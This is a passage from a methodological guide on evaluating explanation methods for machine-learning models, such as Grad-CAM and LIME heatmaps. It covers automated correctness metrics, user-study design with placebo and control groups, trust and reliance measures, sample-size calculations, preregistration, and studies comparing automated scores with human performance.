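The same reply applies to some of the disagreements that Tomsett and colleagues found. Gradient × input ranked first when they deleted the highest-scored pixels first and filled them with the average colour, but last when they deleted the lowest-scored pixels first. These results are compatible because a map can be right about the most important pixels and wrong about the least important.

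A metric that scores random noise above real attributions is flawed under any definition of correctness, because the noise contains no information about the model. A metric is also flawed under any definition if a minor disturbance changes its rankings as much as random reordering would. Differences caused by the number of pixels removed per step are hard to defend too, since people's questions about the model rarely depend on whether a test removes 14 or 56 pixels at a time.

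The replacement colour is harder to judge, because two colours, like two baselines, can correspond to two legitimate questions. Tomsett and colleagues scored the same maps with average-colour and random-colour filling, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.57 to 0.77, depending on the attribution method. This disagreement is acceptable only if the evaluator has a reason to prefer one filling for her purpose.

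Even a clear purpose may not settle every choice. US lenders that refuse credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and *Navigating Disagreement* examines a bank's proposed procedure for selecting them. The legal setting supports some of the procedure's choices but leaves others open. If the ranking depends on an open choice, the evaluator should report the ranking under each option instead of naming a winner.

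## Running a user study of comprehension and trust

Claims about comprehension, trust and reliance are claims about people, so an evaluator has to observe people to support them. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI, or 0.7%, included an evaluation with people.

Existing user studies are often weak. *Position* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 607 papers with user studies and found that most of the studies lacked reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, a comparison with a baseline or placebo explanations. Most also did not closely reflect real users and applications. An evaluator can avoid most of these faults, but only by making the right choices before the study starts.

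### The claim

People can find heatmaps helpful even when the heatmaps don't help them. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) surveyed 97 papers with user studies. Explanations generally increased people's sense that they understood the model, but the effects were mixed when researchers tested that understanding with a task.

A claim is easier to test if it names the people, the task, what the explanation is compared with, and the size of the benefit. One such claim is that birdwatchers who see Grad-CAM maps detect at least 10 percentage points more of a network's mistakes than birdwatchers who see only its output. Testing it requires recruiting people who know about birds, measuring how many mistakes they detect rather than collecting only ratings, and including a group that sees only the output.

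### Predicting what the model will do

Forward simulation tests comprehension directly, because the participant has to predict the model's output. The test is worthless if the explanation contains the answer. LIME, for example, comes with a predicted probability, so anyone who sees the explanation of an input can read off the likely output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore explained one set of inputs and tested people on another:

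1. Participants study 16 examples with their true labels and the model's outputs.
2. They predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They study the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predict the outputs for the same new inputs again, without seeing explanations of them.

The change in accuracy between the two rounds of predictions is the estimated effect of the explanations.

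Participants can also predict a model's output by answering the question themselves. One model in the study was right about 83% of the time, so on randomly chosen inputs, someone who knew the true answers could have predicted its output equally often without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, which reduces this strategy's success rate to 50%.

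In their other task, participants saw an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicted the model's output for an edited version of the input. In one film review, the edit replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the output changed from positive to negative. LIME had given very small weights to all the words it selected, so its explanation did not indicate that the output would change. This task is hard with any feature attribution, because an attribution scores only the words in the original text, not their replacements.

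Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on film reviews and on a table of personal records, from which a model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants, 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, made 2,166 predictions of the models' outputs. LIME raised their accuracy by 11.3 points (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 20.1) with the table, but by only 1.0 point (−8.6 to 10.6) with the reviews. A method that compares the input with a typical example raised accuracy on edited inputs by 9.5 points (1.0 to 18.1). The 11.3-point and 9.5-point gains were the only changes distinguishable from zero.

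These results are weaker than they look. Hase and Bansal tested 20 differences, grouping the same answers once by data and once by task, so about one would be expected to reach significance by chance even if no method had an effect. They also had no group that repeated the test without explanations, so some of the gain may come from seeing the examples a second time. The margins of error were 8 to 13 points, so the study could also easily have missed useful effects of the other methods.

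### Telling right outputs from wrong ones

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) used a task closer to making a decision, in 19 studies with 50 online participants each. In the main task, participants saw a photograph of a bird and four possible species, each with its own explanation, and chose the species they thought was correct. The researchers hid the species names so that participants had to use the explanations and not their own knowledge. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

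With Grad-CAM maps, participants chose the correct species 71.2% of the time when the network was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, which was no better than guessing.

Kim and colleagues also asked participants which species the network had chosen. When the network was wrong, participants answered correctly 53.6% of the time, about twice the rate of guessing. The maps therefore gave people some understanding of what the network had done but did not help them correct it, so an evaluator should not infer usefulness from a test of comprehension.

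The way an explanation is displayed can affect a study's results as much as the explanation method does. Two of the methods in *HIVE* compare parts of the image with prototypes, which are small patches from training photographs. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the HIVE studies hid the activation values these networks use to classify, and asked participants for fine-grained ratings of vague concepts. Kim and colleagues had simplified HIVE's explanations after pilot studies in which people found the full version of one overwhelming. Both positions are reasonable, but the results apply only to the simplified display.

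### Finding a fault that nobody has mentioned

Developers often want an explanation to reveal that a model depends on something it should not. An evaluator can test this by planting such a fault and seeing whether people find it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* did this with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants assessed models that classify dogs by breed. Some models were sound, but in others a planted signal, such as a tag or a striped pattern, determined the output for one class.

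The researchers told one group of participants about possible misleading signals and told the other group nothing. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
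| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The researchers conclude that only TCAV led participants to reject the faulty model, and only when they knew what to look for. That is correct if rejection means a rating below 3. But participants who didn't know about the signals rated the faulty model one point lower than the sound one when they saw SmoothGrad maps, while those without explanations gave both models a 4. The maps may have given people some warning, though a median on a five-point scale is too coarse to show how much.

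The sound model is essential to the design. Among participants without explanations, hearing about possible faults lowered the rating of the sound model from 4 to 3. In a study with only faulty models, this general suspicion would look like skill at finding faults.

A low rating also does not show that the participant found the planted fault, since she may have disliked something else. The study asked participants for their reasons too, so a stricter measure would count how many named the signal. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly counted the students who mentioned snow.

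### Who takes part

Participants should resemble the people the claim is about. Online workers are quick to recruit, but most of them can't judge whether a highlighted region makes sense on an X-ray. The participants in *HIVE* rated their experience of machine learning between "have heard about" and "know the basics", and the bird task was deliberately too hard for people without expert knowledge. That was a good way to isolate the effect of the explanations, but it doesn't show how an ornithologist would use the same maps. Kim and colleagues say an ideal study would involve such experts.

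Results from novices could underestimate or overestimate the benefit to experts. An expert might distrust the output after noticing that a map highlights a branch instead of the bird, a mistake a novice would miss. An expert might also ignore the map because she can already identify the bird.

In AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023), researchers describe their own tests of explanations in realistic settings. Popular general-purpose methods did not improve people's performance on the real uses that had motivated those methods. The researchers also say the studies were time-consuming, which helps to explain why most evaluators use easier tasks.

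Participants must understand the explanations well enough for the test to be fair. Hase and Bansal gave a screening test and excluded two people with low scores, as well as one who finished implausibly fast. The evaluator should set these exclusion rules in advance and apply them equally to every group. If she excluded only people who misunderstood the heatmaps, the heatmap group would then be more careful on average than the control group.

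### What to compare the explanation with

People may do better with an explanation because they also see the model's output, or because having something to look at makes them concentrate. Random assignment to four groups can separate these effects. The accuracies in this table are invented:

| Group | What participants see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No model | The input | 60% |
| Output alone | The input and the model's output | 70% |
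| Placebo | The input, the output and meaningless scores | 72% |
| Explanation | The input, the output and the attribution | 73% |

The output itself improves accuracy by 10 points, being shown some kind of explanation adds 2 points, and the content of the attribution adds 1. A study with only the first and last groups would find a benefit of 13 points and might credit all of it to the attribution. (In a forward-simulation study, the group with output alone sees outputs for the practice examples but not for the inputs it is tested on.)

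Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, ran one of the few studies with a placebo. Their 796 online participants saw bar charts explaining two models that predict Airbnb prices, and chose the model they thought would be more accurate in practice. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The test was on New York listings, so the first model was the right choice.

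Some participants saw SHAP scores. Others saw explanations of two kinds of linear regression, ridge and lasso, and the placebo group saw random scores in the same kind of chart. The researchers used two versions of the data, a dense one with 19 features and a sparse one with eight more. These are the percentages of correct choices:

| Explanation | Dense data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores (placebo) | 49.5% | 60.2% |
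| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

On the sparse data, people shown random scores were right 60.2% of the time. Dinu and colleagues suggest that participants used the prediction errors, which the screen also displayed. Always choosing the model with the smaller error would give the right answer in five of the ten comparisons on dense data and six of the ten on sparse data, close to the results of people shown random scores. People could therefore solve part of the task without the explanation.

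SHAP's 69.5% was 9.3 points above the placebo. Without the placebo group, it would have looked like an advantage of almost 20 points over guessing. Ridge regression did 13.5 points worse than the placebo on the same data. However, each regression was both the explanation and the model, so the differences between the rows may be partly due to the models rather than the explanations.

A placebo explanation made of random scores can make people less accurate, so the study still needs a group that sees only the model's output. Suppose people are right 70% of the time with the output alone, 62% with random scores and 68% with a real attribution. People do 6 points better with the real attribution than with the placebo, but 2 points worse than with no explanation.

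Before recommending a method, an evaluator should also compare it with a simple alternative. In a 2021 study that also compared results from people with automated scores, Nguyen and colleagues found that feature attributions were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images.

### Trust ratings

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people how confident they are in a model or whether they would use it. Such ratings are easy to collect, but they are a poor substitute for testing whether people can predict the model's output. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. On film reviews, they estimated that a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points in participants' accuracy at predicting the output. A composite of several methods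 was among the highest-rated explanations for both text and tabular data but did not clearly improve participants' predictions.

The participants in *HIVE* also overestimated what they had learned. After the task, they rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 on average, where 4 meant "good", but they lowered this to 3.5 after learning their scores. They still valued the explanations, and would give them up only for a model that was more accurate by 6.2 points for low-risk uses and 10.9 points for high-risk ones.

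High ratings are misleading if people also give them to wrong explanations or outputs. In another *HIVE* task, participants saw one output with its explanation and said whether they believed the output. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they believed 72.4% of the correct outputs and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. A researcher who asked only about belief could report that people usually trusted the network and miss that their trust barely depended on whether it was right.

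Kim and colleagues attribute this misplaced belief to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for something one already believes. However, no group judged the outputs without explanations, so the maps may not have caused it. People may believe a computer about two-thirds of the time whatever it shows them. To find out whether an explanation raises trust in wrong outputs, the evaluator needs a control group that rates the same outputs without it.

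### Reliance on right and wrong advice

Reliance is harder to fake, because the participant has to make a decision. The evaluator needs two numbers: a, the share of right advice that people follow, and b, the share of wrong advice that they follow. In a task with two options, where a share p of the advice is right, people's accuracy is

accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b)

Suppose 80% of the advice is right, and people without an explanation follow 70% of all advice, whether right or wrong. Their accuracy is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%. If an explanation leads them to follow 90% of all advice, their accuracy rises 12 points to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, even though they are no better at recognising wrong advice and now follow more of it. If only half the advice had been right, their accuracy would have been 50% with or without the explanation. In both cases, reporting how often people follow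 right advice separately from how often they follow wrong advice would show that both rates rose from 70% to 90%.

When people estimate a number, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the person's first estimate, m is the model's output and u₂ is the person's final estimate. Someone who first values an apartment at $800,000, sees a model's estimate of $1.2 million and settles on $1.1 million has a weight of 300,000/400,000 = 0.75. The measure separates people who changed their minds from those who agreed with the model from the start, though it is undefined when the first estimate equals the model's. Because it ignores direction, someone who lowers her estimate from $800,000 to $600,000 gets a weight of 0.5, the same as someone who moves halfway towards the model's estimate. It also does not show whether the person should have followed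 the advice.

Explanations can increase or reduce reliance on wrong advice. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a research catalogue from the participant-recruitment company Prolific, summarises a preregistered 2025 experiment in which 308 people received answers from language models. Explanations made people rely more on the answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanations were inconsistent. An explanation therefore seems able to reduce over-reliance when it exposes a fault the reader can see. The explanations were in words, so the result may not apply to heatmaps, although seeing the snow in the husky experiment also reduced people's trust.

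The harm from wrong explanations may outlast the decision. Prolific's *Explainable AI* describes a 2025 study of 160 people working with an AI system, in which incorrect explanations damaged their reasoning, their knowledge of how to do the task, and their joint performance with the system. A study that records only whether people followed the advice would miss the damage to their knowledge, so testing participants again without the model is worthwhile.

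### When a correct explanation hides a mistake

In one set of experiments, the explanation was correct by design because it was the model's own formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 online participants to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its output. The model used either two or eight features, but the apartments and outputs were the same across these conditions. The first two experiments also included a group with no model.

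The two-feature formula improved comprehension. People who saw it predicted the model's output more accurately than any other group. But they did not follow the model's output more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model, even though doing so would have made their estimates more accurate.

One test of whether people notice errors used an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its estimate was far too high. People who saw the formula corrected this estimate less than people who saw only the output. The result held in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels.

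This probably happened because the numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In a third experiment, participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, and the formula no longer made a difference. In a fourth, participants who were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms corrected the model more, and again the formula had no significant effect. Both changes are easy to make in a real system, and the effect of the warning is direct evidence that the right information can reduce over-reliance.

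The study would have missed all this if it had used only ordinary apartments. People with a model did better than people without one on those, but worse on a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model also overpriced. An evaluator should therefore include some cases that she knows the model gets badly wrong.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also found that stated trust and behaviour can differ. In the first experiment, people were slightly more confident (by 0.25 on a five-point scale) in the two-feature model shown with its formula than in the eight-feature model shown without one, but they followed both models' predictions equally closely. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment.

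### How many people

The number of participants depends on the smallest difference worth detecting and on how much people vary. For two groups of equal size,

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / δ²

where n is the number of people in each group, δ is the difference to detect and σ is the standard deviation of people's scores. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size δ if it exists, z₂ is 0.84. To detect a difference of 10 points in accuracy when the standard deviation is 20 points,

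n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 10² ≈ 63

Comparing six attribution methods with a control group takes seven groups, or 441 people. The total changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | People per group | Seven groups |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 63 | 441 |
| Difference of 5 points instead of 10 | 252 | 1,764 |
| Standard deviation of 33.3 points instead of 20 | 175 | 1,225 |
| Correction for six comparisons | 97 | 679 |
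| 40 questions per person instead of 10 | 37 | 259 |

With 50 people per group, as in *HIVE*, and a standard deviation of 20 points, a study has 80% power only for differences of about 11 points or more. Many of the standard deviations in *HIVE* were larger than 20 points. For example, the standard deviation was 33.3 points for people choosing between species with Grad-CAM maps when the network was right. A difference of a few points between two of the methods in *HIVE* is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

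The correction is necessary because each comparison is another chance of a false positive. With six comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive can be as high as 26% even if no method has any effect. Dividing the 5% by six keeps the overall chance at or below 5%, but raises z₁ to 2.64. Comparing the six methods with each other would add 15 comparisons.

The last row assumes that people are right 60% of the time on average. If each person answers only 10 questions, luck on individual questions causes about half of the variance in their scores. With 40 questions, the standard deviation falls from 20 to about 15 points. Asking more questions is often cheaper than recruiting more people, until participants get tired. The questions should also cover many inputs, because Dinu and colleagues found that differences between individual listings were larger than almost every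 other effect they estimated.

An evaluator can recruit fewer participants by showing each person several conditions, but what people learn in one condition may affect their responses in the next. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found this kind of problem in a pilot study. Participants who had seen the model's simple formula for earlier apartments gave first estimates closer to the model's output, even though they had not yet seen that output. The researchers then changed the design to collect everyone's first estimates before introducing the model.

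Paying online participants need not cost much. The *HIVE* study of Grad-CAM cost $70 for 50 people, who spent about seven minutes each at $12 an hour. Paying 441 people for the same time at that rate would cost a little over $600. Kim and colleagues say the real obstacles are the time and expertise needed to design the study and build the interface, and they have published their code to reduce both.

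### Preregistration

Preregistration means publishing a dated record of the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. It matters because user studies leave many choices open. A researcher with five measures of trust and three rules for excluding participants could run 15 analyses. If the results were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 54%. The plan should therefore name one main measure, the exclusion rules, the number of participants and the comparison that would count against the claim.

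Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a small pilot to choose a sample size that gave their first experiment 80% power to detect a $50,000 difference in how far people departed from the model's output. They predicted that people would follow the simple, visible model more closely, and reported that this prediction was wrong. They had no firm expectation about the unusual apartments, so they registered only the prediction that the groups would differ. Seeing the formula made people worse at correcting the model, so the researchers registered that specific prediction for the second experiment, which confirmed it. The confirmation is much stronger evidence than the original finding, because the researchers could not have chosen the hypothesis to fit the new data.

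The unplanned analyses were kept separate. In one of them, people did worst with the eight-feature formula. This suggests that too much detail is harmful, but that is a hypothesis for another study to test.

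## Whether scores computed without people predict what people gain

User studies cost much more than automated tests, so evaluators would like to use automated scores instead. They can do so only if explanations with better scores also help people more. Some researchers have tested this by making explanations of known correctness and measuring what people learn from them. Others have compared the automated scores of real attribution methods with how well people did when using those methods' explanations.

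### Correctness set at known levels

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, generated curves of 200 points by a random walk and added a bump 30 points wide to each at a random position. Curves with an upward bump were Class A, and those with a downward bump were Class B. The random walk produces peaks and valleys of a similar size, so the bump is hard to spot without help. The researchers used the class as the output of a supposed AI instead of training a model, so they knew for certain which part of each curve decided the output.

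Each curve came with a heatmap, and in the fully correct version the highlighted region covered the bump. For the other versions, Baer and colleagues slid that region sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the bump. The colours, noise and smoothness were the same at every level. Nobody could read the class directly from the heatmap, because it marked where the bump was but not its direction.

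Each of the 200 participants saw only one level of correctness. They predicted the AI's output for 20 training curves, learning the answer after each, and then for 20 test curves without feedback. The heatmaps stayed visible throughout. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Overlap with the true region | Average test accuracy | Standard deviation | People who named the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 of 51 |
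| 85% | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 of 48 |

People's accuracy was 14.6 points lower with heatmaps that were 70% correct than with fully correct ones (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 22.2), and 16.5 points lower with heatmaps that were 55% correct (9.0 to 24.0). Correctness therefore affects comprehension, at least when it falls far enough and people have no other information to rely on.

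The step from 100% to 85% was inconclusive. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points, but the confidence interval runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues treated a loss of 10 points, or two extra errors in 20 questions, as large enough to matter, and their data are consistent with both no loss and a loss of that size. The result is therefore not evidence that 85% is good enough. With the spread of scores they observed, a two-sided test would need about 160 people per group to have 80% power to detect a true difference of 6.6 points.

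### A threshold or a floor

Accuracy fell by only 1.9 points between the 70% and 55% levels, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a loss of 10 points. They interpret this plateau as a sign of a threshold between 100% and 70%, though they say four levels are too few to establish the shape of the relationship.

A simpler explanation is that at 70%, people's accuracy was already within 4.4 points of chance, so it could barely fall further. A 10-point loss would have been possible only if the heatmaps had led people towards the wrong class.

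A steady decline fits the results about as well as a threshold does. Between 100% and 70%, accuracy fell by an average of 7.3 points per step. Another drop of that size would bring it to 47.1%, but people who guess still get about 50%. The observed 52.5% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so it is consistent with guessing.

People shown maps with 55% overlap did little better than chance. Such maps would still look good in a controlled test, because a highlight of the same width in a random position would overlap the bump by about 17% on average. Every group saw a heatmap, so the study cannot show whether these maps were merely useless or drew attention away from the bump.

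### Two groups behind one average

With fully correct heatmaps, people's scores formed two clusters, one near chance and one well above it. Twenty-three of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right. If they averaged 90% and the other 28 averaged 52%, the group's average would be the observed 69%. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody scored above 75%. Lower heatmap correctness mainly reduced the number of people who succeeded, while the rest stayed near chance at every level.

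The published averages and standard deviations imply that correctness accounted for about 13% of the variance in people's scores. The rest came from luck and differences between people. Even a perfect measure of correctness would therefore have correlated with individual scores at only about 0.36.

After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Of the 23 high scorers with fully correct heatmaps, 12 named the peaks and valleys, 9 named something else (such as the overall trend), and 2 found no pattern. Some may have learned to recognise the shape under the highlight without being able to describe it. Short answers are also hard to classify, and two coders initially agreed on 86.5% of them.

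At 85% correctness, 17 people named the rule, slightly more than at 100%, but only 8 of them got at least 16 curves right. This may be because the heatmaps on the test curves were also out of place, so people who knew the rule could still look at the wrong part of a curve. Test accuracy in this design depends both on what people have learned and on how well the heatmaps guide them during the test.

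### When self-ratings tracked performance

Participants also rated five statements, including whether they understood how the AI worked. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, these ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43. Within that group, the ratings tracked accuracy only among the high scorers (0.21 to 0.33) and not among the others (−0.15 to 0.10). At lower levels of correctness, most of the correlations were close to zero. People's sense of understanding also fell less than their performance. At 55% correctness, 37% agreed that they understood the AI, compared with 59% at full correctness.

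Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because most of the variation in accuracy at 70% and 55% was luck, which no rating could have tracked. The near-zero correlations at 85% are more informative, because many people there did better than chance. But with 51 people, a correlation has a margin of error of almost 0.3, so the difference between the correlations at 85% and 100% may be due to chance.

The wording of the question matters too. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared people's ratings with their errors in another task. Satisfaction with the practice phase correlated with error at −0.39, so more satisfied people tended to make fewer mistakes, but satisfaction with the AI agent correlated with error at only −0.07. To rely on ratings because they work for correct explanations, an evaluator would first have to know that her explanations were correct.

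### Judging whether a network is right

Comparisons of real methods use explanations that people might actually see, but the methods differ in more than correctness. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people whether a network had labelled a photograph correctly. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence, and most also saw one kind of explanation. The photographs were a mixture of correctly labelled, wrongly labelled and adversarial images (images with tiny changes designed to fool the network). These are the average accuracies:

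| What people saw besides the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal Perturbation searches for the small set of pixels that keeps the class's score highest. The salient-object map comes from a separate program that finds the most prominent object without using the classifier. This map did about as well as Grad-CAM, so information about the network in the heatmaps contributed little to people's success in this task.

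Nguyen and colleagues correlated people's accuracy with three automated scores on 150 correctly labelled photographs from each dataset. The correlations were 0.15 to 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dogs and Extremal Perturbation on both datasets.

However, all three scores measure how well a heatmap matches a box that people drew around the object, so they measure plausibility rather than correctness. The study is good evidence against using these scores to predict how well people will judge labels, but it provides no evidence about whether correctness would predict this.

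### Predicting what a network will say

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested comprehension and used scores that are meant to measure correctness. Participants studied five images with the network's outputs and explanations, then predicted its output for seven new images without explanations. They did this three times. About 240 people completed each of three tasks, roughly 30 for each kind of map. The usefulness of a map is

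utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

averaged over the three rounds. For example, people who trained with Grad-CAM on huskies and wolves averaged 82.5%, compared with 61.6% for people without explanations, which gives a utility of 1.34. In this table, bold marks a significant improvement over no explanation:

| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
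|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Placebo map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The husky classifier relied on the background, the leaf classifier distinguished two plant families by fine details, and the third network often confused red foxes with kit foxes. Explanations helped with the first two tasks but not with the third.

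Colin and colleagues found that none of three correctness metrics (deletion, insertion and µFidelity) predicted which maps were useful. The relationship was weak and, if anything, negative, and they warn that making maps more correct by these metrics may make them less useful. The data are too limited to support that warning, because each task compares only six methods, and with six points a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant. The study shows that these metrics are not strong, dependable predictors of usefulness, but it could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

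Colin and colleagues attribute the failure on foxes to a general limit of heatmaps, which can show that the network used the ears but not whether it used their shape, size or colour. They measured how similar the highlighted patches of the two classes looked, and found that maps were less useful when the patches were more alike. Their published values give a correlation of about −0.75 between similarity and usefulness over all 18 combinations of method and task. But similarity can't be the whole explanation, because Integrated Gradients significantly helped people with leaves even though its leaf patches were as similar as those from any method on the foxes.

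### Three kinds of measure, no agreed winner

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compares Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and LIME using people's ratings, people's task performance and seven automated metrics. The analysis covers 166 graduates in information and communication technology. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants saw three photographs with saliency maps, estimated how often the network classified images of that class correctly, and judged which of six more photographs it would classify correctly.

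Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the maps. People estimated the network's accuracy best with Grad-CAM, with an average error of 18.1 points. The average error was 2.2 points larger with Guided Backpropagation and 3.2 points larger with LIME. On the further photographs, people were wrong 37% to 40% of the time, so none of the maps helped much. Guided Backpropagation did best on four of the seven metrics, including deletion.

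Kares and colleagues suggest that Guided Backpropagation may suit audits, where correctness matters most. This advice is risky because the method's maps can look the same for a trained network and one with random weights. Grad-CAM's lead among human participants may not be due to the method itself, because its maps were laid over a clearly visible photograph, while LIME's photograph was faint and Guided Backpropagation's maps had none behind them. However, all participants also saw the original image above the map.

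They also tested, separately for each map, whether each metric predicted how people's errors varied across classes. Of 21 associations, 12 were significant, and by their reading 7 of those linked better scores to larger errors. For instance, people using LIME made larger errors on classes where its insertion score was better.

Two of the seven reversals involve Sparseness, for which Kares and colleagues count a low value as good. Sparseness normally rises as a map concentrates on fewer pixels, and its ranking of the three maps here was the reverse of the ranking from their other complexity measure. When the direction is corrected so that a high value counts as good, 7 associations are in the expected direction and 5 are not, and Guided Backpropagation scores best on five metrics.

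The significance tests probably overstate the evidence. Everyone judged the same 12 classes, so each metric had only 12 values per map. The analysis accounted for differences between people but not for differences in difficulty between classes, so a metric could seem to predict people's errors because it happened to be high for the difficult classes.

### Counterfactual explanations

The weak link between automated scores and human evaluations also appears in explanations other than heatmaps. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output, such as a different odour that would have made a model call a mushroom edible. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) had 167 people rate 85 such explanations for qualities like plausibility and sufficient detail. They compared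 the ratings with seven automated metrics, such as the number of features changed and the distance from the original input.

Across all 85 explanations, only one metric, the "trust score", correlated significantly with the combined rating (0.31). It measures how much closer the changed input is to examples of its new class than to examples of any other class. The other correlations were all below 0.1 in absolute value.

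The pooled figures combine datasets with opposite patterns. For mushrooms, several metrics had correlations of −0.38 to −0.64 with ratings, which Liedeker and colleagues take as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. For obesity, the significant correlations were positive, which suggests a preference for fuller explanations. (The rating scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so both preferences would be the other way round if the researchers did not reverse the scale before calculating the correlations.) Heart disease showed no clear pattern. Combining metrics did not help much, as most of the statistical models that used several metrics predicted ratings worse than guessing the average.

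With only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. It also measured opinions rather than comprehension, and nearly all its metrics measured the size or realism of a change. The study supports the general warning against unvalidated metrics, but it can't show whether more correct explanations help people more.

### Why the link looks weak

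One possible reason is that the methods being compared are almost equally correct. With 51 people per group, Baer and colleagues could not determine the effect of a 15-point loss of correctness, and the studies by Nguyen and colleagues and by Colin and colleagues had about 30 people per method.

*Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) included a much larger difference in correctness. Crowdworkers predicted a classifier's output from texts with highlighted words, which one of the methods chose at random. On film reviews, a small neural network changed its output after about 7% of the words were deleted in LIME's order of importance, but only after 68% were deleted in random order. Across the methods, deletion scores correlated moderately with people's predictions. This supports the idea that large differences in correctness show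 up in people's results. But the highlights may also have given the answer away, since anyone who sees "hilarious" highlighted can guess that the output was positive.

Small differences between methods can't fully explain the husky results, because those maps differed widely in usefulness and the correctness metrics still failed to predict how useful they were.

Visual complexity may account for some of that. Colin and colleagues estimated complexity by how much JPEG compression shrank each map. Simpler maps were more useful on the husky task, but the pattern was unclear for leaves, and complexity did not explain the failure on foxes. Plain gradient maps were among the worst for huskies but among the best for leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that these speckled maps suit fine details such as leaf veins, while coarse maps suit large areas such as a snowy background. If so, a map's usefulness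 depends on the size of the features the network relies on, which a correctness score doesn't reflect. Only Baer and colleagues kept the appearance of the explanations constant, and in their experiment correctness made a difference.

People can also solve some tasks from the image alone. Nguyen and colleagues found that participants often judged ImageNet labels correctly even when the heatmap missed the object, so a better heatmap could not have helped them much. This does not explain the results on dog breeds, which most people can't identify, or on huskies and wolves. Half of the network's outputs in the husky task were wrong, so recognising the animal did not help people predict them.

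Noise can weaken a correlation on either side:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the scores × reliability of people's results)

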